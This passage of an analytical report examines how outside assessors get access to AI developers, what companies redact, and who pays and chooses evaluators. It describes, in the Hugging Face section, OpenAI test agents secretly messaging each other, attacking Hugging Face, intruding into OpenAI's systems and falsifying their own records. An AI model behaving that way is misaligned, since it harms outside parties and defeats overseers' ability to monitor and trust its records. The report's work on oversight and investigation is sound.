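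The levels also have no category for staff interviews or for logs of how a company's agents behave in-house, because Charnock and colleagues designed them for tests of dangerous capabilities. An assessor with AL3 access could therefore know a model very well but still know very little about the company that developed it.

### What deeper access puts at risk

Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert wrote their report for a task force at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence and security institute in London. Google supported the project, and the authors consulted 39 experts, including people from AI developers and evaluation groups. Their matrix rates how much each kind of access contributes to various security risks. A "high" rating means the access is a primary route for an attack that would otherwise be much harder.

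| What the assessor can do or see | Risks that the task force rates "high" |
|---|---|
| Send prompts and see outputs | Getting round the model's safety controls |
| Read the model's internals | Theft of the model; accidental exposure |
| Change the model's internals | Tampering; getting round safety controls; harmful use; access that outlasts the agreement |
| See configuration, such as system prompts | None |
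| See training data | Learning how to build a similar model; accidental exposure |
| See evaluation data and results | Accidental exposure |
| Use connected tools and systems | Access that outlasts the agreement |
| Use the computing infrastructure | Stolen log-ins; access that outlasts the agreement |

The task force considers the power to change a model the most dangerous kind of access, since an attacker could plant a flaw that affects everyone who uses the model afterwards. But even letting someone send prompts carries some risk of theft, because a competitor could collect enough answers to train an imitation.

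The matrix groups reading activations with reading the model's weights and rates the risk of theft as "high" for both. That rating makes sense for weights, but Apollo is asking for activations. Charnock and colleagues warn that activations could help someone reverse-engineer a model, but the developer can reduce that risk by keeping the model on its own servers and giving assessors access through a controlled interface. A company that cited the matrix to refuse Apollo's request would be overstating the risk.

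Hurel and colleagues call their ratings indicative and acknowledge that some of the threats are hypothetical. One of their real examples is LLaMA, a model Meta distributed to approved outside researchers in 2023. The full model, including its weights, soon appeared on a public file-sharing network. The leak is a good argument against sending out copies of a model, but a weaker one against letting assessors examine it on the developer's servers.

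The matrix also leaves out the benefits of sharing. For example, it shows what a company risks by sharing its evaluation results, but not what an assessor would miss without them. A company needs to weigh both before refusing to share.

### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test on many AI agents that were not supposed to communicate with one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what the agents did and, unusually, what the investigators could see at each stage.

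Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR worked at OpenAI's offices with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. As usual, METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 in free credits for OpenAI's models. The agreement listed seven questions, including which models took part, how the agents reasoned and whether they tried to conceal their actions. Six resembled questions METR had proposed a day earlier for such investigations. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the design of the test had contributed.

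OpenAI also set the period under investigation, June 26 to July 13. This left out the unauthorised message boards that agents had been using in training since May, and the agents' intrusion into OpenAI's own systems after July 13. The agreement excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its response to the incident and how training had produced the behaviour. METR had wanted investigators to have a wider scope. Its proposal included searching training data to see how often similar incidents had occurred, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

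METR's team was originally due to spend two days on site, ending on July 31. It started with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected and a partial copy of the message board. It asked for more and received about 200 further transcripts, but the full set of 1.2 million board entries arrived late on the last day. METR wrote in its first draft that it couldn't draw confident conclusions.

OpenAI invited the team back for August 5 and 6. By then, METR had proposed a broader set of data, which OpenAI said would take substantial time to assemble. METR agreed to continue with what it had, provided its report made the gaps clear.

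During the second visit, the team found a way to measure those gaps. It picked 100 messages at random from the board and searched the transcripts for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the team could match only three of those to an agent in the transcripts. OpenAI repeated the exercise with about 300 messages and estimated that METR had seen roughly 30% of the relevant activity. Other assessors could copy this method. METR couldn't count transcripts it hadn't been shown, but it could use the board, a second record of the same events, to identify messages from agents whose transcripts were missing.

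OpenAI then gathered a much fuller set of transcripts and invited the team back again for August 15 and 16. This time it used a simple search for agents that had interacted with the board, which brought the total to about 1,300. METR drew another 100 messages, traced 93 to the exact action that produced them, and linked six more to agents in the set. Parts of many transcripts were still missing, so METR estimated that it had a little over 90% of the activity on the main board.

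METR learned only on its third visit that some agents had managed to falsify parts of their own records, so a report based on the planned two days would have missed this. It found falsification in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, and every case it saw was a small test. METR's openness about the gaps in its drafts seems to have helped, because OpenAI arranged both return visits to address them.

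METR still had to take a good deal on trust. OpenAI supplied both sets of records, and METR couldn't search the company's systems itself. OpenAI had deactivated the unreleased model behind about 95% of the attacking agents, so METR couldn't question it. METR saw only one transcript from before July 6 and relied on OpenAI's assurance that nothing critical was missing from that period.

The team couldn't read everything it did receive. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so it delegated most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the attacking agents. METR caught the model making errors and found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, which may have made some summaries too charitable. METR also couldn't rule out that the model had deliberately misled it. People could not have done the same analysis in six days, but a complete record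 is less useful to an assessor if the only way to get through it in time is to rely on an unreliable model.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the broad scope and terms of the investigation. METR's private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public report. METR paraphrased some of the others and marked the paraphrases. OpenAI also removed some figures, parts of METR's methods, and context about how it had trained and used the unreleased model. METR said that, apart from the redactions it had noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions.

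METR made other edits after hearing OpenAI's comments, including changes to emphasis and tone. In a footnote, it cited its need for good relations with companies, as it had in the four-company report, and said it was aware that it might discourage them from inviting investigators after future incidents. These concerns affected its decisions about drafting, editing and redactions, though METR stands by its claims and conclusions. Without the original wording, readers will find it much harder to allow for a softer tone than for a missing number that the report marks as missing.

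In a comment on the LessWrong forum's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, a reader criticized OpenAI for demanding very restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The reader wanted a neutral investigator with the access and editorial independence of the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents. If companies wouldn't agree to that, the reader said, lawmakers should consider compelling them after serious incidents. The criticism of the terms is fair. OpenAI was more generous than its original plan required, but it could have declined to invite METR back, which would have forced METR to publish a much weaker report or none.

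### Keeping the companies' secrets

An assessor who receives more evidence becomes a more attractive target. METR's need-to-know rule for work on unreleased models limits what any one person can leak. The rule probably also lowers the quality of METR's work, since colleagues who don't know about a project can't point out mistakes in it.

In 2026, attackers stole an access key from METR, but it was for public models and gave them little that a paying customer couldn't get. A key to an unreleased model without refusals would have been far more dangerous. Someone later probed METR's systems systematically, which suggests they thought METR was worth the effort. METR often has to trust what developers tell it, and developers likewise have to trust its statement that neither incident exposed anything sensitive.

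Hurel and colleagues recommend that evaluators pass a security check before they get access, that their log-ins expire automatically and that they report any breach. However, their list of precautions makes the developer responsible for every technical measure and leaves none to the evaluator alone, even though a developer can do little to secure the laptop on which an assessor keeps notes.

Working at the developer's offices avoids part of this problem. The Hugging Face team wrote its first partial draft at OpenAI, which sent the document to the team's own accounts the next morning. But investigators can't easily return to the evidence once they leave. METR's report includes some results from the earlier visits that METR could not rerun on the fuller data.

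Tighter security also narrows the choice of assessors. A small university group might be able to judge the evidence but not to keep it secure. A few well-defended organisations would then do most of the assessments, and each would learn the secrets of several competing companies. Charnock and colleagues warn that such evaluators could unintentionally carry knowledge from one company to another.

### Answering a question without handing over the data

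When an assessor needs an answer but not the data behind it, the simplest approach is to ask the company. According to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI once assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. Such an assurance reveals almost no confidential information, but the assessor has no evidence to check it against.

A company employee can also help the assessor examine data. OpenAI's copy of the message board contained about 20 million entries, and METR worked directly with only the 1.2 million that followed the agents' usual naming pattern. It examined the rest with an OpenAI researcher and concluded, partly from a random sample, that they did not look like deliberate messages. This is much better evidence than an assurance from the company, although a sample could easily miss a few unusual messages.

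A small disclosure can sometimes help an assessor check a much larger set of estimates. The transcripts did not show when each action happened, so METR estimated the times from clues in the text. It then chose 20 actions and asked OpenAI for the true times. Its estimates for those actions were accurate to within a few minutes. Because METR chose the actions, OpenAI could not select only those whose times were easy to estimate.

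Some technologies can replace part of the trust between companies and assessors. A secure enclave is a sealed computing environment where an assessor could test a company's data without being able to copy it. A zero-knowledge proof lets a company prove a statement about its data without revealing anything else. Charnock and colleagues think such tools could allow deeper access, but note that enclaves still require everyone to be online at once and that the tools need to handle large computations more efficiently. The tools also can't show that the company supplied all the relevant data, so even a perfectly secure analysis of METR's first 285 transcripts would have missed most of the attack.

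A company can also release only totals. In an August 2026 pilot, Anthropic gave outside teams aggregate results from about 250,000 conversations, without the conversations themselves. This keeps outsiders from reading what users wrote, but the totals are only as reliable as the method used to sort the conversations.

Suppose 25 of 250,000 conversations contain some dangerous behaviour, and an automated classifier finds all 25 but also wrongly flags one in every 1,000 of the others. It will report about 275 cases, about 250 of them false alarms, and the problem will look 11 times as common as it is. Another classifier might raise no false alarms but miss 20 of the 25 cases, making the problem look a fifth as common as it is. An outside team that sees only the total can't tell which has happened.

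If the team were allowed to read a few dozen of the flagged conversations, it would quickly find the false alarms. Missed cases are much harder to find. If there were 20 among almost 250,000 unflagged conversations, the team would have to read about 12,500 to expect to find one. It would do better to add some dangerous conversations of its own to the data and count how many the classifier flags.

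## Who decides what is published, and what readers made of a redacted report

An assessor can see a great deal inside a company without the right to publish most of it. The contract between them usually determines how much reaches the public. In October 2026, journalists learned some of the terms that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted from outside evaluators. METR's assessment of research speed at Anthropic, published on November 5, showed how one set of terms could affect a finished report.

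### Four terms in a contract

People use "editorial control" for several contract terms with very different effects. Suppose an assessor's draft reads, "The monitoring system missed 12 of 40 test attacks, so we rate the risk as moderate."

A company with the right to approve the whole text can block the report or withhold approval until the assessor softens the rating. It may never have to do either, because an assessor who wants to publish has a reason to soften the report from the start. Before the four-company pilot, METR had to submit certain evaluation reports to companies for review and approval.

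A company that may only redact must leave the rating as written, but it can remove a figure such as "12 of 40". How much readers lose depends on what the contract lets the company remove. Redactions limited to customer data would affect little of the report. A right to remove "any non-public information" would cover nearly everything an assessor learns inside the company, so the report could give a verdict with none of the reasons for it. Reuters saw a contract that can bar an evaluation firm from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. If such a contract defines "confidential" broadly enough, the developer has almost as much power as if the whole report needed its approval.

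A company that can only comment on a report might point out that three of the missed attacks were duplicates, and the assessor would correct the figure to 9 of 37. Corrections like this help readers, but comments about wording are riskier because an assessor who hopes to be invited back may accept them too readily. METR changed the emphasis and tone of its Hugging Face report after OpenAI commented on it.

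The fourth term is the assessor's right to tell readers that the company removed something. A weak version lets the assessor say only that redactions exist. A stronger one lets it add that its rating depends on a figure the company removed, or that it thinks the company should have allowed the figure to be published. This right doesn't restore the missing evidence, but it prevents the company from redacting in secret.

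### The negotiations of autumn 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that companies should let outside evaluators publish their main conclusions "without editorial control". Within days, OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" for assessors. But as recently as October 5, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, two people with knowledge of the talks told Reuters. By October 8, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed, according to one person.

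The companies worried that evaluators working in their offices would take trade secrets to rivals. One measure under discussion was to have company employees watch the embedded teams at work. Another was to bar evaluators from working at a second company while embedded at the first. Both might prevent leaks, but few employees will talk freely about a colleague's mistakes while someone from the company is watching, and an evaluator who can work at only one company can't compare it with its competitors.

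Anthropic replied that the account did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had already worked with controlled their own methods, criteria and conclusions, and what they published. It reserved the right to comment on and approve reports from new firms while those firms learned how its models worked. OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports. Its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

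Neither reply rules out what the sources described. Anthropic confirmed that it wanted approval rights over some evaluators, and OpenAI kept a power to redact, which could remove most of the evidence from a report. The sources were anonymous, so outsiders can't tell whether "control" meant approval, redaction or both.

Neither side had an outside standard to appeal to. Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers had signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence in late September. It listed independent evaluation among its four safety measures but did not specify how evaluators should work. Evaluators had set out their own minimum conditions in a public letter, asking for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers signed the letter, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton.

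METR published its own proposal on October 14. According to Reuters, it asked developers to allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and to be open about redactions and the limits of access. METR did not insist that companies stop redacting, but it later wrote, in summarising its approach to transparency, that an assessor should be able to disclose whether a company redacted anything and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted material.

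### Anthropic's three tiers

The next day, Anthropic announced the arrangement under which six METR staff now work inside the company. Reuters reported that they have roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, except that they can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about its risks, incidents or practices. It can require "narrowly defined" redactions, and METR can question them publicly without revealing what they cover.

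News accounts differ on what those redactions may include. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch story, lists customer data, privileged information and architecture as what Anthropic may remove from a report. Reuters says METR can't see these three categories at all. Anthropic's power to redact is very limited if UA.News is right, but if Reuters is right, the permitted redactions are on a separate list, which readers would need to see to judge how narrow it is.

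An evaluator in the first tier carries out a narrow investigation and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. An evaluator in the second tier gets more information and can publish without approval. METR is the only evaluator in the top tier. The table compares these tiers with the terms of METR's two risk assessments.

| Arrangement | Can the company block the conclusions? | What can it remove? | What can the evaluator tell readers about it? |
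|---|---|---|---|
| METR's four-company report | No, but it could leave silently | Any non-public information about itself | METR noted removals it considered highly relevant |
| METR's November 2026 assessment | No | Any non-public information | That Anthropic redacted, and whether findings depended on it |
| Anthropic's first tier | Yes | Anything | Whatever Anthropic approves |
| Anthropic's second tier | No | Some information | That it disputes a redaction |
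| Anthropic's third tier | No | Narrowly defined information | That it disputes a redaction |

SecureBio is in the first tier for its review of Anthropic's chapter on chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and stronger publication rights afterwards. Starting a new partner on a small project is reasonable, but it means SecureBio is writing about a company that will then decide whether to expand its access and rights. Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, was to be Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, and in mid-October the two companies were still working out what Faculty could see and how it would report.

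Anthropic compared embedded evaluation with the way regulators place permanent inspectors in the largest banks. But a bank doesn't choose its inspectors or write their terms, and the inspectors report to a regulator that can order the bank to change.

OpenAI has promised something similar, according to UA.News, but its statements are less specific than Anthropic's. It said in September that companies and assessors should agree on scope and access before testing and disclose their methods and conflicts, and that assessors should control their findings. Together, that statement and OpenAI's October reply to Reuters give evaluators a right to mention major redactions. Neither limits what OpenAI may redact or promises that an evaluator may dispute a redaction in public. Outsiders have meanwhile kept working at OpenAI. On October 22, METR announced the results of the three-week attack on OpenAI's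 monitoring system, which tested one safeguard and did not assess the company.

### Eleven weeks of internal data

METR's November assessment began before the embedded arrangement and is separate from it, as Anthropic co-founder McCandlish pointed out in a statement that ETV Bharat reproduced. It therefore tests the older kind of terms, under which Anthropic could redact any non-public information.

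METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much of any change was due to AI, and whether anything was likely to stop it. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people worked on this for METR from August 12 to October 29. METR held about 15 interviews with key staff. The interviews covered a wide range of topics, but METR and Anthropic had agreed on the scope beforehand and excluded particularly sensitive topics.

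Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, measures of training compute (the computing power used to train models), and historical data on how efficiently its methods turned compute into ability. According to the passages that Mowshowitz quotes, METR also saw headcounts, which staff the company credited with progress, surveys, counts of code written, and spending on AI agents. METR considered the two Anthropic researchers who worked most closely with it to be the company's best-informed on the subject. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld relevant information that it considered too sensitive.

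METR worked from records and interviews. Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models. METR could therefore analyse Anthropic's scores for these models but couldn't run its own tests to check whether the scores fairly measured what the models could do.

METR's main conclusion was that by October 2026, Anthropic's models were probably improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a true figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised it. Most METR staff on the project held this view, and the others disagreed to some extent. METR had thought a marked acceleration would be surprising, because research tends to yield diminishing returns and depends on ever more compute, so other inputs would have to grow remarkably fast to compensate (uncutnews.ch's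 *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reprints this passage in German).

### How the index comparison works

The main public evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that the research group Epoch AI designed. The index combines results from many benchmarks into a single score for each model. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

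Suppose, for example, that the scores used to rise by 10 points a year and now rise by 19. The company then makes as much progress in 12 months as it used to make in nearly 23. At the two ends of METR's interval, a year of progress at the current rate would previously have taken 18 months or about 34.

A single lucky model could produce the same 19 points. If one model jumped 9 points above the old trend and later models went back to gaining 10 a year, progress would appear to double in speed in the first year, but the faster pace would not last. Distinguishing a one-off jump from a steeper trend requires results from later models. Mowshowitz thinks someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could still argue that Mythos was a one-off jump.

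METR had access to three newer models, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic finished training them between July and October, according to The Indian Express, and had released none of them. Brinsa reports that they made a lasting change look more plausible than a one-off jump. They are also the reason METR's estimate is higher than the 1.7 that Anthropic gave in its Haiku 5.5 system card, as Infobae notes. Outsiders could not have made this comparison from public documents, so here readers did learn something from METR's access.

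Other calculations give lower figures. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR offered two possible reasons: the figures for Anthropic's earlier progress may have been too low, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

The baseline also matters, because Anthropic's progress may have been unusually slow before late 2025, which would make almost any later pace look fast. In the example above, if the company's normal pace was 13 points a year and it gained only 10 during a slow period, then 19 points is about 1.5 times normal.

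METR also had to make an assumption about how difficulty is distributed across the tasks. An index puts easy and hard tasks on one scale, but nobody can directly observe how far apart they should be. The larger the assumed gap between last year's hardest tasks and this year's, the larger the advance a model makes by mastering this year's. Under different assumptions, METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well, according to Brinsa. The 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not these assumptions or the choice of which models to include, so it does not mean that the data rule out a figure of 1.2.

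METR also lists reasons why it may have underestimated the change. Some growth rates seem to have risen further in recent months, and the index has sometimes understated how much models' real-world effects were growing. But the estimate could also be too high, because the index favours tasks whose answers a computer can check, and Anthropic's models may have improved less on other tasks.

### How much of the change is due to AI

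METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It subjectively estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, though it thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on the share.

The staff's own accounts were hard to use. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but that they now tried far more with AI. Another said hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal Slack polls, staff voted with emoji on how much the best internal model sped up their work, and the average answer was about 12 times. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence.

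Even if an answer of 12 were accurate, the effect on the company could be much smaller. Suppose a project takes ten days, five spent writing code and five waiting for a training run. If AI makes the coding 12 times as fast, the project still takes about 5.4 days, so it is less than twice as fast as before.

The 80% estimate affects whether Anthropic has crossed its early-warning threshold of two years' progress in one. If the causes add up, then at twice the old pace, AI supplies 0.8 of the extra 1.0, and the company would be moving at 1.2 times the old pace without it. AI would be making research about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be (2 ÷ 1.2). For AI alone to double the speed, the overall pace would have to be about 2.7 times the old one, which is within METR's range but well above its central estimate. Cotra, who thinks Anthropic appears to have crossed the threshold, may be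 counting differently, and whether a doubled overall pace is enough could depend on the exact wording of the policy.

### What Anthropic took out

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic then removed the majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to Mowshowitz, this included the analysis of what might slow progress. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR says some redactions are hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect, so an assessor's right to say that something is missing also has limits.

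METR concedes that the public version lacks "evidence transparency", Cotra's standard of letting outside scientists read the evidence and judge it themselves. She supports this standard partly because it lets people evaluate the evaluators. If an assessor publishes only a verdict, nobody can tell a careful investigation from a careless or overly friendly one. METR wrote that the public has to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal" in this case.

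How much a reader loses depends on the kind of evidence that is missing. An assessor can withhold the details of a simple measurement and still give readers the result. But much of what Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure what it showed as a whole. Conclusions from such evidence depend heavily on who interprets it. Readers know that most of the METR team favored one conclusion, but they can't examine the evidence to decide whether they agree.

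Readers also can't tell whether the missing evidence would strengthen or weaken METR's case. Mowshowitz infers that METR published only the part of its case that it was free to publish, and that the full case is stronger. That is plausible, because a company that removes information that would help others go faster will tend to remove the best evidence of what made it faster. But METR emphasised that the redacted evidence was ambiguous, and its understanding of possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detail.

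Readers can check one case where a private text differed from a public one. In its public August risk report, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the company's central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Anthropic's public sentence may have been true, but it sounded more reassuring than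 the company's private view, and the public learned this only because an outsider had read both versions.

### Would the evidence have been a roadmap?

Anthropic told METR that the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could accelerate other developers. McCandlish said the details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive, and that sharing them risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would worsen the risks that concerned METR. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check and called this a trade-off. Brinsa notes that METR recorded Anthropic's reasoning without endorsing it.

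The argument is convincing for some of what METR saw. A history of which training methods saved the most compute would help a competitor save compute too, and a list of the staff responsible for the biggest advances would help a recruiter. Cotra argues that companies need detailed public evidence so that they can copy each other's safety work, but copying is a problem when the evidence shows how to develop AI faster.

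This justification is less convincing for evidence about results. A rival can do little with knowing whether a bottleneck will slow Anthropic within a year, unless it also learns how Anthropic plans to get around the bottleneck. For everyone else, that forecast is among the most important parts of the assessment. Anthropic may have had a good reason to redact the forecast, but it isn't obviously a "roadmap".

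The argument also gets stronger as AI speeds up research, because the details become more valuable to competitors. It would therefore justify telling the public least when progress was fastest. A company that accepted the argument but wanted to limit its effect could publish rounded figures, or release the evidence a year later, when rivals would have less use for it. It could also let a second assessor read the full report and say whether they agreed. Mowshowitz favours the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would let legislators see the evidence without necessarily revealing it to competitors.

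Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public later in November. Nothing in METR's account suggests that this influenced the redactions, but it does affect how much credit the company should get for allowing the main finding to be published. A finding that a company's models are improving twice as fast as before may frighten people who worry about losing control of AI, but it may also attract investors. McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. METR's unfavourable May review was a better test of how much criticism the company will tolerate.

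In October, Anthropic said it would have evaluators share "evidence and reasoned conclusions" about risk. The November assessment contained the conclusions but little of the evidence. Under the third tier, METR could have publicly disputed particular redactions, such as those on bottlenecks, and Anthropic would have had to defend each one separately instead of giving one general reason for them all.

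### What survived in the news

Many of the reports conveyed more uncertainty than their headlines. Infobae announced in its headline that Anthropic's models now advance at double their previous speed. Its article gave METR's range of 1.3 to 3, the 95% interval and the weakness of the Slack polls, and covered the redactions under their own subheading. Bot Mutiny, an unsigned blog, mentioned the redactions in its headline and reported the lower estimates of 1.1 and 1.4. Rodriguez used the heading "AI is now building AI twice as fast", although staff had told METR that AI mostly assists people with the research and makes few fully autonomous contributions. Rodriguez did give the range, and explained that Anthropic had removed most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure.

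Shortening the finding introduced some errors. KSL, a broadcaster in Utah, carried an Associated Press story that correctly reported that models were improving around twice as fast on "well specified tasks". But a summary above the story described Anthropic as "accelerating AI development twice as fast as last year". METR estimated a change in the speed of improvement, which doesn't show whether that speed was increasing faster than it had the year before.

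Readers oversimplified the finding on bottlenecks the most. METR saw no evidence of any that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but warned that it was not confident and might be missing important ones. The Indian Express labelled this takeaway "No bottlenecks", though it then quoted METR's more careful wording. Mowshowitz wrote at the top of his post that there were no clear bottlenecks and that a naive extrapolation put full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. He quoted METR's warning further down. Because Anthropic redacted the analysis, readers can't tell whether METR searched thoroughly and found nothing or couldn't search very far.

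Reprinting a report's caveats does not ensure that anyone will use them. uncutnews.ch published METR's redaction summary and its list of limitations almost in full. In a foreword, the editor Patrick Wood remarked that METR had used the word "acceleration" 153 times, and with reason. He then shortened the doubling time in his own measure of AI capability from 3.1 months to 3.0. METR's estimates ranged from 1.3 to 3, which is too wide a range to justify such a small correction.

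### Who changed their minds

The clearest change of mind was at METR itself. Mowshowitz notes that its team had not expected substantial acceleration, but most of those who worked on the assessment came to believe in a doubling. They had seen the redacted evidence, while outsiders who changed their views had only the index, a few interviews and METR's word.

Rodriguez says the report changed the minds of some experts who had thought recursive self-improvement was further off, but she doesn't name them. Mowshowitz also says that many people now expect faster progress. He changed his own forecast only slightly, because he had already expected something like this, and argues that anyone who found the report shocking had been misjudging the situation. He cites Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research as someone who had forecast much less, a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Greenblatt's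 estimate now looks low, but METR's findings don't rule it out, since METR said a speed-up of 1.3 times would not surprise it.

Peter Wildeford, a forecaster, instead stressed that people can see the acceleration only if they include the unreleased models, which are more powerful than anything the public can use. The finding of acceleration depends less on METR's judgement than the rest of the assessment does, because METR published its index estimates and the reasons they vary. But it still relies on Anthropic having supplied accurate scores.

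Some of the apparent agreement among experts comes from shared data. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, extrapolated Anthropic's figures on how much of its research Claude leads, and projected that Claude would lead the company's internal research by mid-2027. Mowshowitz presents this projection as agreeing with METR's report. Both rely on Anthropic's data, so a mistake in how the company measures its own progress could distort both.

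McCandlish promised that in the coming weeks Anthropic would publish its own analysis of how fast its AI is progressing, along with new safety and security measures. Readers will be able to compare that analysis with METR's table of the evidence it could not discuss. If Anthropic publishes something that it made METR remove, either the information quickly became harmless or it would never have given others much guidance.

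## Who pays the assessor, and who chooses it

An assessor that needs something from a developer may soften its report before the developer asks for any redactions. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC (2026) that real independence depends partly on who pays. He added that an auditor who publishes an unfavourable report has to wonder, "Is my business going to dry up?"

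### What METR accepts and what it refuses

METR takes no payment for its risk assessments and is funded mainly by donations. Its named supporters include the Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED), the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and UK AISI. A small part of its income comes from advising the European AI Office on how to assess loss-of-control risks. METR says it has not accepted funding from AI companies, and it refuses donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies. The ban on employee donations is sensible, since someone who holds shares in a developer has a stake in what METR writes about it.

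In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. In all of 2024, it received $13.6 million in contributions, according to CNBC. The comparison is rough because donors may spread a commitment over several years, but METR clearly doesn't need a fee from OpenAI to pay its staff.

Donors can bias an assessor too. People who fund research on loss of control presumably think the danger is real, and METR might be tempted to reach whatever findings would bring in the next grant. Its record is fairly reassuring. In all five of its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, METR agreed that the risk was low or very low, even when it thought the argument for that conclusion was weak.

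METR says that companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI give it access and free tokens. The Hugging Face investigation used about $400,000 of OpenAI's credits, or roughly 0.6% of the $71 million. METR could have paid for those credits itself, but it could not have bought the transcripts of OpenAI's unreleased model or a desk at Anthropic.

METR therefore depends on developers much more for invitations than for money. Its 2026 posts include six that examine Anthropic's models, risk reports or monitoring, and it could not have done most of that work without Anthropic's help. METR has admitted that its need for good relations with developers influenced its reporting, including its decision to leave a few unflattering claims out of the four-company report. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know, even if no one tells them, that their privileged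 access "comes at a cost".

Criticism hasn't ended METR's relationship with Anthropic so far. Five months after METR's unfavourable May review, Anthropic let METR staff work inside the company. But METR had still agreed with Anthropic's verdict on the risk. A report that delayed a profitable launch would strain the relationship much more.

### An assessor with other business at stake

Anthropic chose Faculty, an Accenture business, as its first embedded evaluator. CNBC reported that Anthropic said it would pay Accenture directly because the work was important and urgent. Anthropic also said that there was no settled system for funding independent evaluation, and that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources. Nonprofits, including METR, planned to use their own funds for similar pilots.

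Anthropic's partnership with Accenture may be a bigger problem than the assessment fee. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that the two companies have run a joint business group under a partnership they announced in December 2025. Each company also expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. A harsh report from Faculty could strain the partnership even if Anthropic paid the fee without complaint.

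Suppose a consultancy earns $5 million from assessing a developer and $100 million from other business with it. If a neutral fund paid the $5 million instead, the developer would still control 95% of the money at stake. Proposals that deal only with the assessment fee would do little to make such a consultancy independent of the developer.

In an open letter of September 2026, evaluators argued that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant commercial business with the companies they assess. On a plain reading, that rules out Faculty, unless its parent's partnership with Anthropic counts as insignificant.

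The rule would also suit the evaluators who proposed it, since large consultancies would find it the hardest to meet. But consultancies have the staff that the nonprofits lack. METR employs fewer than 50 people full time, and Kevin Werbach of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab told CNBC that the field is "not robust enough right now". A rule that excluded every firm with other AI business would leave very few evaluators to examine all the major developers. It would make more sense to bar firms only from assessing their own business partners.

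Joint research can create a similar problem even when nothing is sold. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists three earlier projects with OpenAI, including one that tested the company's training against scheming. Apollo will now examine whether OpenAI's training gives models a reason to subvert their developers' controls. Its experience should help, but if a method it had studied with OpenAI and found promising turned out to make things worse, Apollo would have to criticise its own earlier work as well as OpenAI's.

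The Frontier Model Forum is closer to the developers than any of these assessors are, because developers are its members. It doesn't assess them, so they have no report to soften, but it does influence the rules for assessments. It advises developers to give assessors only the information they need, and its members have an interest in that advice because they would otherwise have to hand over more.

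### Honest assessors and a favourable choice

A developer that chooses its own assessor can get a better verdict without pressuring anyone. In the invented example from earlier, 200 developers are high-risk, 800 are low-risk, and assessors classify 80% of each group correctly. Every developer could quietly commission three assessments, under agreements that let it block publication, and publish only the most favourable.

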